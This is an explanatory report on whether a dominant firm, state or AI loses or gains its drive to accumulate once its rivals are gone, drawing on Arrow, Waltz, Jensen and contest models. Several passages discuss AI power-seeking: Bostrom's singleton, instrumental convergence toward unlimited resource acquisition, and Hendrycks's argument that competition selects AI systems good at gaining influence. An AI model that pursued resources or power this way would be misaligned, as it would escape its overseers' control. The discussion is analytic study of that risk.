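# Does eliminating competitors reduce or increase a dominant agent's drive to accumulate?

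## What the question means and how to break it down

Firms, states and rulers accumulate resources and power partly because others compete with them. Several fields have asked, mostly independently, what happens to the drive to accumulate once the last competitor is gone. Economists ask whether a monopolist invests less than a firm facing competition. Scholars of international relations ask whether a state that has outlasted its last great rival will restrain itself or seek more power. Theorists of artificial intelligence (AI) ask the same about a machine, or a company controlling one, that nobody can stop. If competition creates the drive, a winner should accumulate less, and a world with one dominant power may be calmer than a world with several. But losing competitors is dangerous if they were keeping the winner in check.

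### A browser with no competitors

In the late 1990s Microsoft beat Netscape, a much smaller firm whose web browser had led the market. By 2002 Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 96 percent of users, according to *Dean Hachamovitch*, Creative Bloq's profile of the manager who later ran the browser team. Version 6 had come out in 2001. *Ballmer Acknowledges Mistakes, Offers Insights on Roadmap at MIX08* (Schwartz, 2008) reports that version 7 took well over five more years, a gap that Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, called "painfully long". Bill Gates, the company's chairman, had already conceded in a speech to web developers that "we waited too long for a browser release" (*Bill Gates*, 2006).

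The winner slowed down, at least in browsers, but it is harder to say why. Thurrott's *Arc Browser is a Revelation on the Mac*, written long afterwards, attributes the slowdown not to laziness, as many people did at the time, but to Microsoft moving the team to Longhorn, the planned successor to Windows XP, which then ran years late. The team's manager gave a similar account in Microsoft's *What have you guys been doing since IE6?*, a blog post from early 2005. Many of the people who had built the browser's layout and scripting went to work on the foundations of the next Windows. Others moved to instant messaging or the Windows desktop, and a few who were tired of browsers left for Office or the Xbox. Those who stayed patched security holes and made special fixes for large customers. The web developer Willison (2005), in *23rd February 2005*, linked to the post and remarked that for rendering,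 the drawing of pages, the answer to its title seemed to be "not a lot". Ballmer also suggested that tying the browser to Windows may have stifled innovation, since a new browser then had to wait for a new version of Windows.

Microsoft had an obvious interest in saying that its engineers were busy. But suppose they were. A company moves its engineers when it thinks they are worth more somewhere else, and with 96 percent of users already, Microsoft had little to gain from a better browser. The timing also fits this explanation. Mozilla, a non-profit that had inherited Netscape's code, released Firefox in November 2004, and three months later Microsoft announced Internet Explorer 7. The case does not support the idea that Microsoft as a whole lost its drive, because that drive moved to another product.

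### Dominant agents and their rivals

In this report, a *dominant agent* is a firm, state, ruler or AI system that no rival can match in its domain. A *rival* competes in that domain now. A *potential rival* does not compete now but could enter, catch up or break away, as Firefox did when most people thought the browser contest was over.

Whether a dominant agent still has competitors depends heavily on how one defines the domain. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for monopolising a market it called personal social networking. In November 2025 a federal judge found that the agency had not proved its case. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the court found ample evidence that TikTok and YouTube currently compete with Meta, partly because Meta's platforms had shifted from friends' posts to videos picked by an algorithm. Whether Meta had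 rivals depended on whether those videos belonged in the same market as friends' posts.

Each field has its own word for dominance, and the words differ most in what they imply about potential rivals.

*Monopoly* is a term from economics and law. The US Supreme Court defines monopoly power as "the power to control prices or exclude competition". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly* (2008) describes how judges have applied this definition. The department withdrew the report a year later, but its survey of court rulings is still useful. In the case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Hand thought a market share of 90 percent was enough, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was too little. But market share alone doesn't establish monopoly power. Even a firm with no current rival lacks it if a price rise would attract enough newcomers to make the rise unprofitable.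 A monopolist in this sense is therefore safe from potential rivals for some time, while a firm that is merely dominant may not be.

In international relations the corresponding word is *unipolarity*, a distribution of power in which one state far exceeds all others. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) use the term only for material capabilities. A state counts as a pole if it commands an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their goals, and excels in every kind of them: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and competent institutions. Hegemony concerns influence. A *hegemon* has enough power and influence to set the rules for others, and a state can be far ahead in resources without being able to do so. Under unipolarity, potential rivals still exist, with their own armies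 and plans, and some may be growing faster than the leading state.

The most extreme form of dominance is the *singleton*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. By definition, then, a singleton can stop potential rivals as well as present ones, which no monopolist or unipolar state has ever been able to do.

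Agents also differ in what they want resources for. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is a means to something else. Money is an instrumental goal for most people and a final goal for a miser. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, including resources, and calls this the *instrumental convergence* thesis.

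### Drive, stock and rate

"Does the winner accumulate more or less?" runs together three different quantities.

The *drive to accumulate* is how much an agent would give up for one more unit of resources or power. The *stock* is how much it holds, and the *rate* is how much it takes in a given period. Internet Explorer's market share (its stock) stayed above 90 percent for years while Microsoft put less and less into winning more users, so anyone who looked only at market share would have missed the change.

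Bostrom objects to the word "drive" in *The Superintelligent Will* because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower can resist. He points out that people do not have a "drive" to file their tax returns, although nearly everyone has good reason to file them. Here, "drive" means an exchange rate rather than an urge, and that rate can be high even for a coldly calculating agent.

Military spending shows how far the quantities can diverge. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States spent about 4 percent of its national income on defence in 2006, down from an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970, when the Soviet Union was its rival. The share of income, a rough guide to what a country is willing to give up, had fallen by more than half. But because the American economy was so large, that 4 percent still came to 46 percent of the world's military spending, more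 than any other country spent.

### A sum with five terms

To keep these effects apart it helps to write down what an agent gains from one more unit, where a unit may be a customer, a province or a data centre:

gain from one more unit = use value + security value + private benefit − production cost − resistance cost

This breakdown is specific to this reference and is not a standard formula. Its closest precedent is in international relations, where the political scientist Gilpin (1981), in *Growth and Expansion*, a chapter of *War and Change in World Politics*, assumes that a state expands until the marginal costs of further change equal or exceed the marginal benefits. He reasons that if growing power simply brought growing control, one state would eventually rule everything, and that this has not happened because expansion brings rising costs and falling returns. In the preceding chapter,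 *Stability and Change*, the benefits and costs that count are the expected ones. This matters here too, because a potential rival that never appears can still affect what an agent does if the agent thinks it might appear. The five-term sum divides Gilpin's benefits and costs further to separate the parts that depend on rivals from those that don't.

*Use value* is what the unit is worth to the agent for purposes unrelated to rivals. It includes protection against earthquakes or equipment failure, which an agent would want even if it were alone. Use value need not change when a rival disappears.

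*Security value* is what the unit is worth because it protects the agent against rivals. It falls when a rival disappears, but it reaches zero only if no actual or potential rivals remain. It might therefore reach zero for a singleton, but probably not for a monopolist.

*Private benefit* is what an organisation's decision-makers gain personally from its growth, such as pay, prestige or a bigger staff. Eliminating competitors can raise or lower this term. Without competition, managers have more freedom to enlarge the organisation for their own sake, but they also have more freedom to live what economists call a *quiet life*, avoiding the effort and conflict that growth usually involves.

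*Production cost* is what it takes to make, find or run the unit when nobody objects. Losing a rival doesn't necessarily change this cost, though a winner that absorbs the loser's business may produce more cheaply at the larger scale.

*Resistance cost* is the difficulty that rivals and others add to accumulating more. A rival bids for the same engineers, defends its border or cuts its prices. Eliminating the rival lowers resistance cost, but courts, regulators, customers and conquered populations can also resist, and they may remain afterwards.

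The first three terms make up the drive, since together they are what an agent would give up for the unit. The two costs determine whether it has to give up that much. Eliminating a rival therefore lowers a term on each side of the sum, making the unit both less valuable to the agent and easier to get.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that the first unit has a use value of 10, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, that each unit costs 2 to produce, and that private benefit stays at zero. The agent keeps taking units as long as the next one doesn't make it worse off.

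With no rivals, the agent takes 9 units. The ninth has a use value of 2 and costs 2, so the agent breaks even on it, and it would lose 1 on the tenth.

If rivals add 3 in security value and 5 in resistance cost to every unit, the agent stops at seven units. The seventh has a use value of 4, so it is worth 7 in total, and it costs 7. If these rivals vanish, each unit is worth 3 less to the agent, but the agent takes 9 units instead of 7 because each also costs 5 less.

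Other rivals might threaten a lot but resist little, adding 6 of security value and only 2 of resistance cost. The agent then takes 13 units, but would choose only 9 if those rivals vanished. This result requires use values to keep falling past zero, so that the eleventh unit is useless to the agent and the twelfth and thirteenth are a burden, like desert that a state garrisons only to keep an enemy out.

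| Situation | Security value | Resistance cost | Worth of the seventh unit | Cost of the seventh unit | Units taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Rivals who mostly resist | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Rivals who mostly threaten | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 13 |

In this example the number of units is always 9 plus the security value minus the resistance cost. After its rivals fall, the agent ends up with fewer units if the security value was larger than the resistance cost, and more if it was smaller. The drive falls in both cases. Any change in private benefit also adds to the total, so if managers gain 2 from every unit, the lone agent would hold 11 units instead of 9.

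The rate of accumulation follows a different pattern. The agent that goes from 7 units to 9 takes two more and then stops, so an observer might draw opposite conclusions from the periods before and after it stops. The agent that holds 13 when its rivals fall has reason to shrink to 9 if the 2 is a yearly upkeep cost. If the 2 is a production cost that it paid once, long ago, it has reason to drop only the two units that have become a burden. It would then keep 11, so its stock can stay large after the drive that built it has gone.

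The example gives each unit the same security value, but in practice the tenth warship probably protects a country less than the first. Because the security value is constant, if the use values had stopped at zero instead of turning negative, the agent with threatening rivals would have made a profit of 2 on every further unit and never stopped accumulating. The example also leaves out how growth affects further growth. Gilpin notes that a state's expansion makes more resources available to it and brings economies of scale, so each gain can make the next one easier, at least until the countervailing forces offset these advantages.

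### Four views

The literature offers four main views of what a dominant agent does, each of which emphasises different terms of the sum. Some think rivalry creates the drive and expect a winner to ease off, because accumulation has lost its security value and because of the *replacement effect*: a secure monopolist gains less from an innovation that partly replaces profits it already earns. Others think rivals hold the drive back and expect a winner to expand, because resistance has weakened and nobody stops its managers from *empire building*, or enlarging the organisation beyond the size that serves its owners. A third group traces the drive to an agent's goals and expects the loss of rivals to matter little where use value is high. On this ground, Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that even a singleton could have reason to acquire resources without limit. Those who study rulers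 expect a secure one to leave its subjects a good part of what they produce, because it has an *encompassing interest*, a stake in their output large enough that taking everything would make the ruler poorer.

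## The view that rivalry creates the drive

The oldest version of this view comes from political philosophy. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attributed to all people "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He defined power as a person's present means of getting some future good, so he treated it as an instrumental goal. He wrote that some people seek more power because they hope for more pleasure than they already have, but that others would be content with moderate power and pursue more because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have.

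A farmer who wants only her own field needs a wall if her neighbours are armed, then guards for the wall, then more land to feed the guards. She would want none of these if she lived alone. In the five-term sum, everything beyond the field has security value but no use value, so she should lose interest in it once the neighbours are gone.

Hobbes was less sure about that last step. He wrote that kings, who have the most power, first try to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. After that, he thought, some want fame from new conquests, others want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want admiration. His argument supports the claim that eliminating the last rival removes one reason to accumulate, but he did not claim that accumulation must then stop.

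### Why a secure monopolist gains less from an invention

Economists also have an argument that does not depend on fear. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow compared how much a cost-saving invention is worth to a monopolist with how much it is worth to an inventor in a competitive industry.

Suppose that demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold, and that an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from 60 to 50. Before the invention, a monopolist does best by selling 20 units at a price of 80, which earns it a profit of 400. Afterwards it does best by selling 25 units at 75, which earns it 625, so the invention is worth 225 to it.

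In a competitive industry, equally efficient firms sell at their cost of 60 per unit, customers buy 40 units, and nobody makes a profit. If an invention lets only one firm produce for 50, that firm can't charge more than 60, because its rivals would undercut it. By charging just under 60, it takes the whole market and earns about 10 on each of 40 units, so the invention is worth 400 to it. Arrow's inventor earns the same 400 by licensing the method to the whole industry for a royalty of 10 per unit.

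The monopolist gains less partly because it was already earning 400, which the economist Jean Tirole called the replacement effect. It also sells fewer units, so it saves money on fewer units. Arrow's proof for inventions of this size relies on that second fact. The monopolist's gain must be smaller than the saving on the 25 units it sells afterwards, which is 250, while the competitive inventor collects the saving on 40 units.

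Arrow also showed that the gap depends on the size of the invention. If the new method cut the cost to 10, even a monopolist would charge only 55, and firms using the old method could not compete. Either kind of inventor would then earn 2,025, but the monopolist would gain only 1,625 because it already earned 400. That difference of 400 is the largest the gap can get in money, but the ratio is only about 1.25 to 1. The ratio is almost 1.8 to 1 for the cut to 50 and approaches 2 to 1 for very small improvements. Compared with a competitive firm, then, a secure monopolist neglects small improvements the most.

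The monopolist still has a reason to invent, since it would pay up to 225 for the method in the first example. If that method cost 300 to develop, it would be worthwhile only under competition.

The result also applies only to winners protected by barriers to entry, because Arrow uses "monopoly" to mean a market where only the monopolist can invent. He regards a firm as closer to competition if its lead is temporary and newcomers could end it with their own inventions. By that standard, Microsoft was not a secure monopolist in browsers in 2002, because Mozilla could still enter. A monopolist threatened by entry has a further reason to invent, which is to keep a newcomer from getting the invention.

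### New products can reverse the ranking

Arrow's proof covers inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. The result can differ when a new product sells alongside the old one, because a firm that owns both can set their prices together. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, studied new products of lower quality than the old one, such as disposable cameras, and found that a secure monopolist can gain more from adding one than a competitive firm would.

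An example with two customers shows why. A keen photographer would pay up to 130 for an ordinary camera and 80 for a disposable one. A casual photographer would pay up to 100 and 70. The ordinary camera costs 60 to make and the disposable costs 20. A monopolist that sells only the ordinary camera charges 100, sells one to each customer and makes a profit of 80. If it adds the disposable at 70, the casual customer switches to it, and the monopolist can raise the price of the ordinary camera to 120 without losing the keen customer. Its profit rises from 80 to 110.

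Now suppose that competing firms sell the ordinary camera at its cost of 60. A newcomer with the disposable can charge the casual customer at most 30, or that customer will buy the ordinary camera instead, so the newcomer gains only 10. It saves as much on the casual customer as the monopolist does, but it doesn't sell an ordinary camera whose price it could raise.

Moresi and Schwartz find that the monopolist gains more from the new product when every customer buys one version or the other, as in this example. When some customers buy neither, the monopolist may gain more or less. It never gains more if the new product is of higher quality than the old, at least when competitors sell the old one at cost. Chen and Schwartz (2010), in *Product Innovation Incentives*, had already found that the monopolist can gain more when the products differ in taste rather than quality. In all the cases Moresi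 and Schwartz analysed, consumers are worse off under monopoly, even when only the monopolist would introduce the product.

The replacement effect is therefore a better guide to what a dominant firm does with its main product than to whether it develops new ones. A firm could let its main product stagnate and still invest heavily in new products.

### How much contestants spend

Arrow's comparison leaves out what rivals spend on fighting each other. Economists study that spending with contest models, in which agents use up resources competing for a prize. In the simplest version, n equal players compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Players don't get their spending back, even if they win.

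If a player spends x and the others together spend S, its expected gain is V·x/(x + S) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when V·S/(x + S)² = 1. Since the players are equal, S is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives V(n − 1)/n². With a prize of 100, the results are:

| Players | Each spends | All spend together |
|---|---|---|
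| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the field shrinks from ten players to two, each remaining player spends more, because its own spending has a bigger effect on who wins. Once only one player is left, it spends nothing, since nobody else wants the prize. So in this model, the fact that a firm fights harder as its competitors drop out doesn't show that it would keep fighting once they were all gone.

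The pattern is different when one player pulls ahead of a rival that stays in the contest. Suppose each unit of effort costs the weaker of two players nine times as much as it costs the stronger. The stronger player puts in 9 units, the weaker puts in 1, and the stronger wins nine times out of ten. It has cut its effort from 25 to 9 without eliminating its rival. On this account, a dominant agent should ease off even while a weak rival survives.

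The model leaves out resources that are useful in themselves. The players' spending only improves their chances, so it is worthless to a player who is alone. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005), a survey of economic models of conflict without a government, describes a version that includes useful resources. Two countries divide their resources between guns and butter, where butter stands for everything people consume, and guns determine which country gets all the butter. If each country has 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into one unit of butter, each ends up spending 50 on guns. With perfectly secure property, each would spend nothing on guns and produce 100 units of butter.

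Removing the threat therefore ends the country's accumulation of arms and doubles its accumulation of factories, so whether its drive appears to fall or rise depends on which is counted. The model cannot settle whether the country would also try to enlarge the 100 units it started with, because it takes that amount as given.

### States that only want to be safe

Political scientists known as defensive realists apply similar reasoning to states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz reasoned that states have no higher authority to protect them, so each has to look after its own survival. He concluded that their first concern is to maintain their position rather than to gain as much power as possible, partly because a state that seeks too much power tends to unite the others against it.

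A world of such states can still become heavily armed, as Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and all may end up with more weapons and no more safety, even if none wanted to conquer anybody. Jervis argued that this *security dilemma* is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

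Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, modelled the point about attack and defence with two equal states that decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and whether to attack. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least a given multiple of the defender's arms. If the states are patient enough and arms cost little enough compared with the gains from conquest, both keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. They stop at one unit each if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, at three if it needs 1.5 times, and at eleven if it needs 1.1 times. If equal arms are enough to win, they never stop.

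The arms buildup stops while both rivals still exist, so a state that arms for safety can reach a point where it has enough. This supports the view that rivalry creates the drive, because it suggests that the security motive depends on the size of the threat and doesn't grow without limit. When defence is difficult, though, a state may need a great many arms to be safe.

In an earlier model, from Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), two states repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack. Powell found conditions under which neither ever attacks, but both must keep spending enough on their forces to make an attack unattractive. Fearon points out that arms do not accumulate in this model, so the states are in effect choosing how many soldiers to employ each year. A state could therefore cut its army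 as soon as the threat disappeared. In Fearon's own model weapons last, so a victor would still own the ones it had built.

### Whether the victor can stop arming

Powell's and Fearon's models each contain only two states, so a victor has nobody left to arm against. In Fearon's, the contest ends when one side wins, and the winner collects a larger income in every later period. The models therefore assume that victory brings relief from arming, so they cannot be evidence that it does. Fearon is more careful in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013), where he discusses two kings who each want the other's taxpayers. He writes that winning a war frees a king from arming against the loser, or at least from arming "as much".

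An example from Skaperdas shows why that qualification matters a lot. Two states share 100 units of butter in each of two periods, and each has to spend 20 on guns. If they settle, each gets 50 and nets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, war destroys 20 units and each has an even chance of taking the other 80, so each expects to net 20. In the second period, the winner keeps all 100 units and needs no guns because the loser is gone. Before the fight, an even chance of that 100 is worth 50 to each state, compared with 30 from another settlement. War is therefore the better choice for any state that values the second period more than half as much as the first.

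If the victor instead keeps spending 20 on guns, perhaps because other states are watching, the second period is worth 40 rather than 50, and war is the better choice only if the state cares more about the future than about the present. In this example, the whole case for war comes from what the victor expects to save on guns.

An agent that expects to relax after winning has an extra reason to win. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, weigh a similar incentive against the losses from war in a model with trade. War stops trade and can be destructive, but it secures the victor's gains and removes the cost of arming later. If rivalry does create the drive to accumulate, the period just before the last rival is defeated could be unusually dangerous, even though the period afterward may be calm.

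### Competition as a filter

The agents discussed so far chose to accumulate because it served them. Competition can also produce acquisitive agents by eliminating those that are not, without any agent choosing to become acquisitive.

Suppose two firms start out the same size. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 10 percent a year. The other spends more on its staff and its town, and grows by 5 percent. After 50 years the first firm is about ten times as large as the second. Together they now reinvest a larger share of their earnings, even though neither firm has changed its behavior. If large firms can also undercut small ones or buy them, the second firm may disappear.

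The blogger Scott Alexander popularised this argument among people concerned with AI in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He argued that when competitors are all trying to get more of one thing, whoever sacrifices some other value to get it gains an advantage, and the rest must do the same or die out. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to AI systems, arguing that competing companies and armed forces would keep and copy whichever systems served them best. Over time, this would favour systems that were good at gaining resources and influence, whether or not their designers had wanted that.

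Once a single agent is left, it can spend on other things without losing out to rivals. Alexander saw some hope in that, because a power strong enough to end the competition could protect what competition would otherwise destroy, if it cared about the right things. But competition also selects which agent is left. A firm that has outgrown all its rivals by reinvesting probably has managers, pay schemes and habits suited to reinvesting, and these do not change when its last rival disappears. The firm can then survive whether it relaxes or carries on. The selection argument explains why agents in a competitive world are acquisitive much better than it explains why a winner would stop, and at most it implies that the drive fades slowly.

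### How much of the drive is about security

Arrow's result would hold even if no firm ever felt threatened, because it concerns the profits a monopolist already has. The selection argument does not depend on fear either, but it does not imply that a winner will ease off soon. The rest of the case depends on security value making up a large part of the drive. In the guns-and-butter example it clearly does, since each country spends half its resources on guns. Real countries usually spend a much smaller share on their militaries, as the United States did even during its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

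A defence budget probably understates how much a state accumulates for security, because the state may also want steelworks, allies or a larger population partly for protection. Firms have no defence budget, and nobody can easily say how much of a new data centre is for customers and how much is to stay ahead of a competitor. But if most of what an agent builds would be worth having without rivals, losing its last rival removes only a small part of its reason to build.

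## The view that rivals hold the drive back

Rome destroyed Carthage, its great rival in the western Mediterranean, in 146 BC. About a century later, the historian Sallust traced Rome's decline to that victory. Until then, he wrote in *The War with Jugurtha*, "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state". Afterwards, by his account, a few nobles controlled the treasury and the provinces, generals shared the spoils of war with their friends, and powerful neighbours drove soldiers' families from their homes. In *Catiline's War* he wrote that the lust for power grew first and the lust for money followed.

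In Sallust's account, individual Romans grew greedier, and they took much of what they gained from other Romans. Fear of Carthage had kept them working for the state, and they began working for themselves once that fear was gone. In the five-term sum, private benefit changed. But Sallust could not separate the effect of losing that fear from the effect of new wealth. He says peace also brought an abundance of everything people prize most, so greed may have grown simply because there was more to take.

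### From victory to expansion

The general argument starts from the premises that resistance limits what an agent takes and that victory removes resistance, which would explain why a winner takes more. Two further premises, that an agent's interests grow with its reach and that each new frontier exposes it to a new threat, would explain why it doesn't stop.

Resistance limits what agents take, but removing it may have little effect. In the earlier example, the agent whose rivals mostly resisted took only two more units once they were gone, because diminishing returns then stopped it. Sallust wrote in *Catiline's War* that neither plenty nor want reduces avarice. If he was right, greedy people are an exception to diminishing returns and keep taking until somebody stops them.

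Defeating a rival also removes only that rival's resistance, and it may provoke more resistance from others. Regulators, for instance, may start watching a firm they ignored while it had competitors.

The case for continuing expansion depends more on the other two premises. A state with a trading post abroad has reason to care who controls the road to it. If the state takes the road, it has a new border with whoever lives on the other side. Each gain can therefore make the next one more valuable, which works against diminishing returns.

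Suppose again that the first unit has a use value of 10, the second 9 and so on, and that each costs 2 to produce, so that a lone agent takes 9. Now suppose that every unit it already holds adds 0.5 to the worth of the next, because the agent has one more thing to protect. It then takes 17. If every unit held adds 1, the next unit is always worth 10 and the agent never stops. But large holdings are usually harder to run, and the result changes a lot if every unit held also adds 0.5 to the cost of the next:

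| Worth that each unit held adds to the next | Units taken if costs stay at 2 | Units taken if costs rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 9 |
| 1 | No limit | 17 |

Expansion can continue without limit only if new interests and threats multiply fast enough to outweigh both the fall in use value and the rise in costs. The agent also has to be somewhat short-sighted. If taking one province means having to take another to protect it, a careful ruler would consider whether both together are worth taking before taking the first.

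### Managers who value size

Sallust's point about insiders has a counterpart in economics. Managers of large companies usually own only a small part of the firm, so they may want things that shareholders don't. Around 1960 several economists asked what would happen if managers wanted a larger firm.

William Baumol, in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), suggested that managers try to maximize revenue as long as profits stay high enough to satisfy shareholders. In the example of Arrow's argument, the monopolist's highest possible profit before its invention is 400, which it earns by selling 20 units at 80. If shareholders will accept a profit of 300, its managers can cut the price to 70 and sell 30 units, which raises revenue from 1,600 to 2,100. Managers in a competitive industry where firms sell at cost can't do this, because they have no profit to give up.

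This is empire building, but it benefits customers, who pay less and buy more than they would if the managers served the shareholders faithfully. Baumol's managers also stop at 30 units, because selling more would push profit below the minimum.

In *Managerial Discretion and Business Behavior* (1963), Oliver Williamson assumed that managers value a large staff, perks, and profits they can invest as they please. He expected them to indulge these tastes where competition is weak and owners have little control. A bigger staff is a form of growth, but managers can enjoy perks without enlarging the firm. Williamson's theory therefore predicts more spending on whatever managers like, and whether that means growth depends on their tastes.

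In *The Economic Theory of "Managerial" Capitalism* (1964), Robin Marris assumed that managers want growth for its own sake. He argued that a firm has to keep adding new products to grow, and that faster growth eventually makes its investments less profitable. If managers push growth too far, the share price falls until the firm is cheap compared with its assets, and a buyer can take it over and replace them. Managers are therefore restrained by rivals for control of the company, who remain even if the firm beats every competitor in its product market. A dominant firm would escape this restraint only if it became too big to buy or gave its managers enough votes to block a takeover.

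### Jensen and the cash left over

These theories explain why managers might want growth, but they deal less with where the money comes from. The financial economist Michael Jensen addressed that question in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). He defined *free cash flow* as the cash a firm has left after funding every project worth more than it costs, given what investors could earn elsewhere.

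Suppose a dominant firm takes in 100 and has good projects that need only 40, leaving free cash flow of 60. Its shareholders could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. If the managers put the 60 into a venture that earns 4 percent a year forever, it yields 2.4 a year, which is worth only 24 to the shareholders. The venture makes the firm larger but costs its shareholders 36.

Jensen argued that competition normally restrains managers by pushing prices down towards the lowest average cost, so they have to run the firm efficiently if it is to survive. This pressure is often weaker where a firm earns *rents*, which are returns above what its resources could earn in another use. Activities that earn large rents also tend to produce large amounts of free cash flow, so managers tend to have the most spare money where competition restrains them least.

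Managers have several reasons to keep the money rather than return it to shareholders. Paying it out shrinks the resources they control, and they might later have to raise money from investors, who would look closely at their plans. Growth also gives managers more power, tends to raise their pay, and creates senior posts in firms that reward middle managers with promotions.

Jensen proposed debt as a remedy, because managers who promise higher dividends can later cut them. A firm that borrows money to buy back shares has to pay its lenders, or they can take it to bankruptcy court. If the firm in the example owed 50 in interest, its managers would have only 10 left to waste. Borrowing also has costs, including a greater risk of bankruptcy. Jensen thought debt would matter less for a fast-growing firm with more good projects than cash, because such a firm has to keep raising money from investors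 anyway.

Jensen's main evidence came from the American oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the industry expanded. Then consumption fell, leaving companies with too much capacity but high profits. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for 200 leading American firms. The oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration, although estimates he cites valued the resulting oil and gas at less than a dollar for every dollar spent, in some cases less than 60 cents. They also bought companies in other industries. Mobil, for example, acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired an office equipment maker.

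Investors seem to have agreed that this was wasteful. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration, whereas other industrial firms' share prices tended to rise when they announced new investment. Shareholders in Phillips, Unocal and Arco gained 20 to 35 percent when those companies cut investment and paid out cash. Diamond Shamrock lost 2 percent of its market value on the day it announced plans to cut its dividend and spend another $100 million a year on exploration.

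But oil companies had plenty of competitors, and their extra cash came from a jump in the world price. The evidence shows what managers may do with money they have no good use for, not what they do when rivals disappear. Broadcasting, which Jensen discusses briefly, is closer to a protected winner. Regulators limited the number of licences and how many each owner could hold, so broadcasters earned high profits that they could not reinvest in more stations. According to Jensen, they spent the money partly on diversification and partly on inefficiency. The inefficiency looks more like a quiet life than empire building.

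His theory also implies that beating a rival matters less in a young industry than in a mature one. A winner that still has many good projects can spend all its profits on them, and its shareholders would want it to. Managers do the most damage when a dominant firm keeps earning those profits after its good projects have run out.

### States without a counterweight

Waltz came to a similar conclusion about governments. His earlier theory suggests that a secure state has little reason to expand, but by 2000 he had to explain why the United States was enlarging NATO after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which the alliance was built to resist. "In the absence of counterweights, a country's internal impulses prevail," Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*.

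The impulses Waltz had in mind were mostly domestic. President Clinton gave major speeches in favour of enlargement in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many voters of Eastern European descent. American arms makers lobbied for enlargement because new members would have to buy modern weapons. Clinton and his advisers also wanted to help young democracies, although Waltz thought a military alliance was a poor tool for that.

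His two positions are compatible. Rivals put pressure on a state to be prudent, and the strongest state can ignore that pressure for a while without suffering much, but it won't necessarily expand. Waltz wrote that without a threat, policy can become "capricious", and his example was that the United States did little about the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole made it an issue in the coming presidential election. Waltz had once hoped that American preoccupations at home would lead to forbearance abroad, but he added that he "would not bet on it".

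He also thought that expansion would lead to more expansion for a time and then undermine itself. Each new NATO member needed protection and gave the alliance a reason to worry about unrest near that member's borders, and he saw no logical place to stop west of Russia. He argued that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. In his view, weaker states also fear what a dominant power might do later, even if it behaves well now, and some eventually arm or form alliances against it, restoring the resistance whose absence had allowed it to expand.

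Waltz could not say how soon this would happen. Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would soon rise to balance the United States. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he conceded that he and Waltz had been wrong about the speed. The most likely challengers had problems at home, and second-rank powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Balancing a state that was already dominant also proved harder than balancing one that was still rising. The delay is some evidence that victory can remove resistance for many years.

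Layne believed that a hegemon has to keep expanding even if it only wants to preserve its position, because it must "keep knocking down actual and potential rivals". He quoted the Athenian leader Alcibiades, who argued for the disastrous invasion of Sicily by warning that if Athens stopped ruling others, others might rule Athens.

When a hegemon expands to make itself more secure, its drive to expand depends on how dangerous potential rivals could become. William Wohlforth, who disagreed with Layne, argued that once one state is strong enough, other states would lose more than they gained by opposing it. If Wohlforth is right, a hegemon meets little resistance but also has little to fear. The reason Layne gives for expansion would then be weaker, and the hegemon would need another motive, such as the domestic ones that Waltz described.

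### Why a hegemon might change a system that favours it

In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Jervis (2006) asked why a state as safe as the United States would want to change the world. He began with reasons to expect a hegemon to preserve the existing international order. It sits at the top of that order and did much to create it, and no state has more to lose from change or more power to prevent it. The United States paid for its position through a large defence budget and high dues to the United Nations, but it benefited from the central role of the dollar and could block most political initiatives that would have hurt it.

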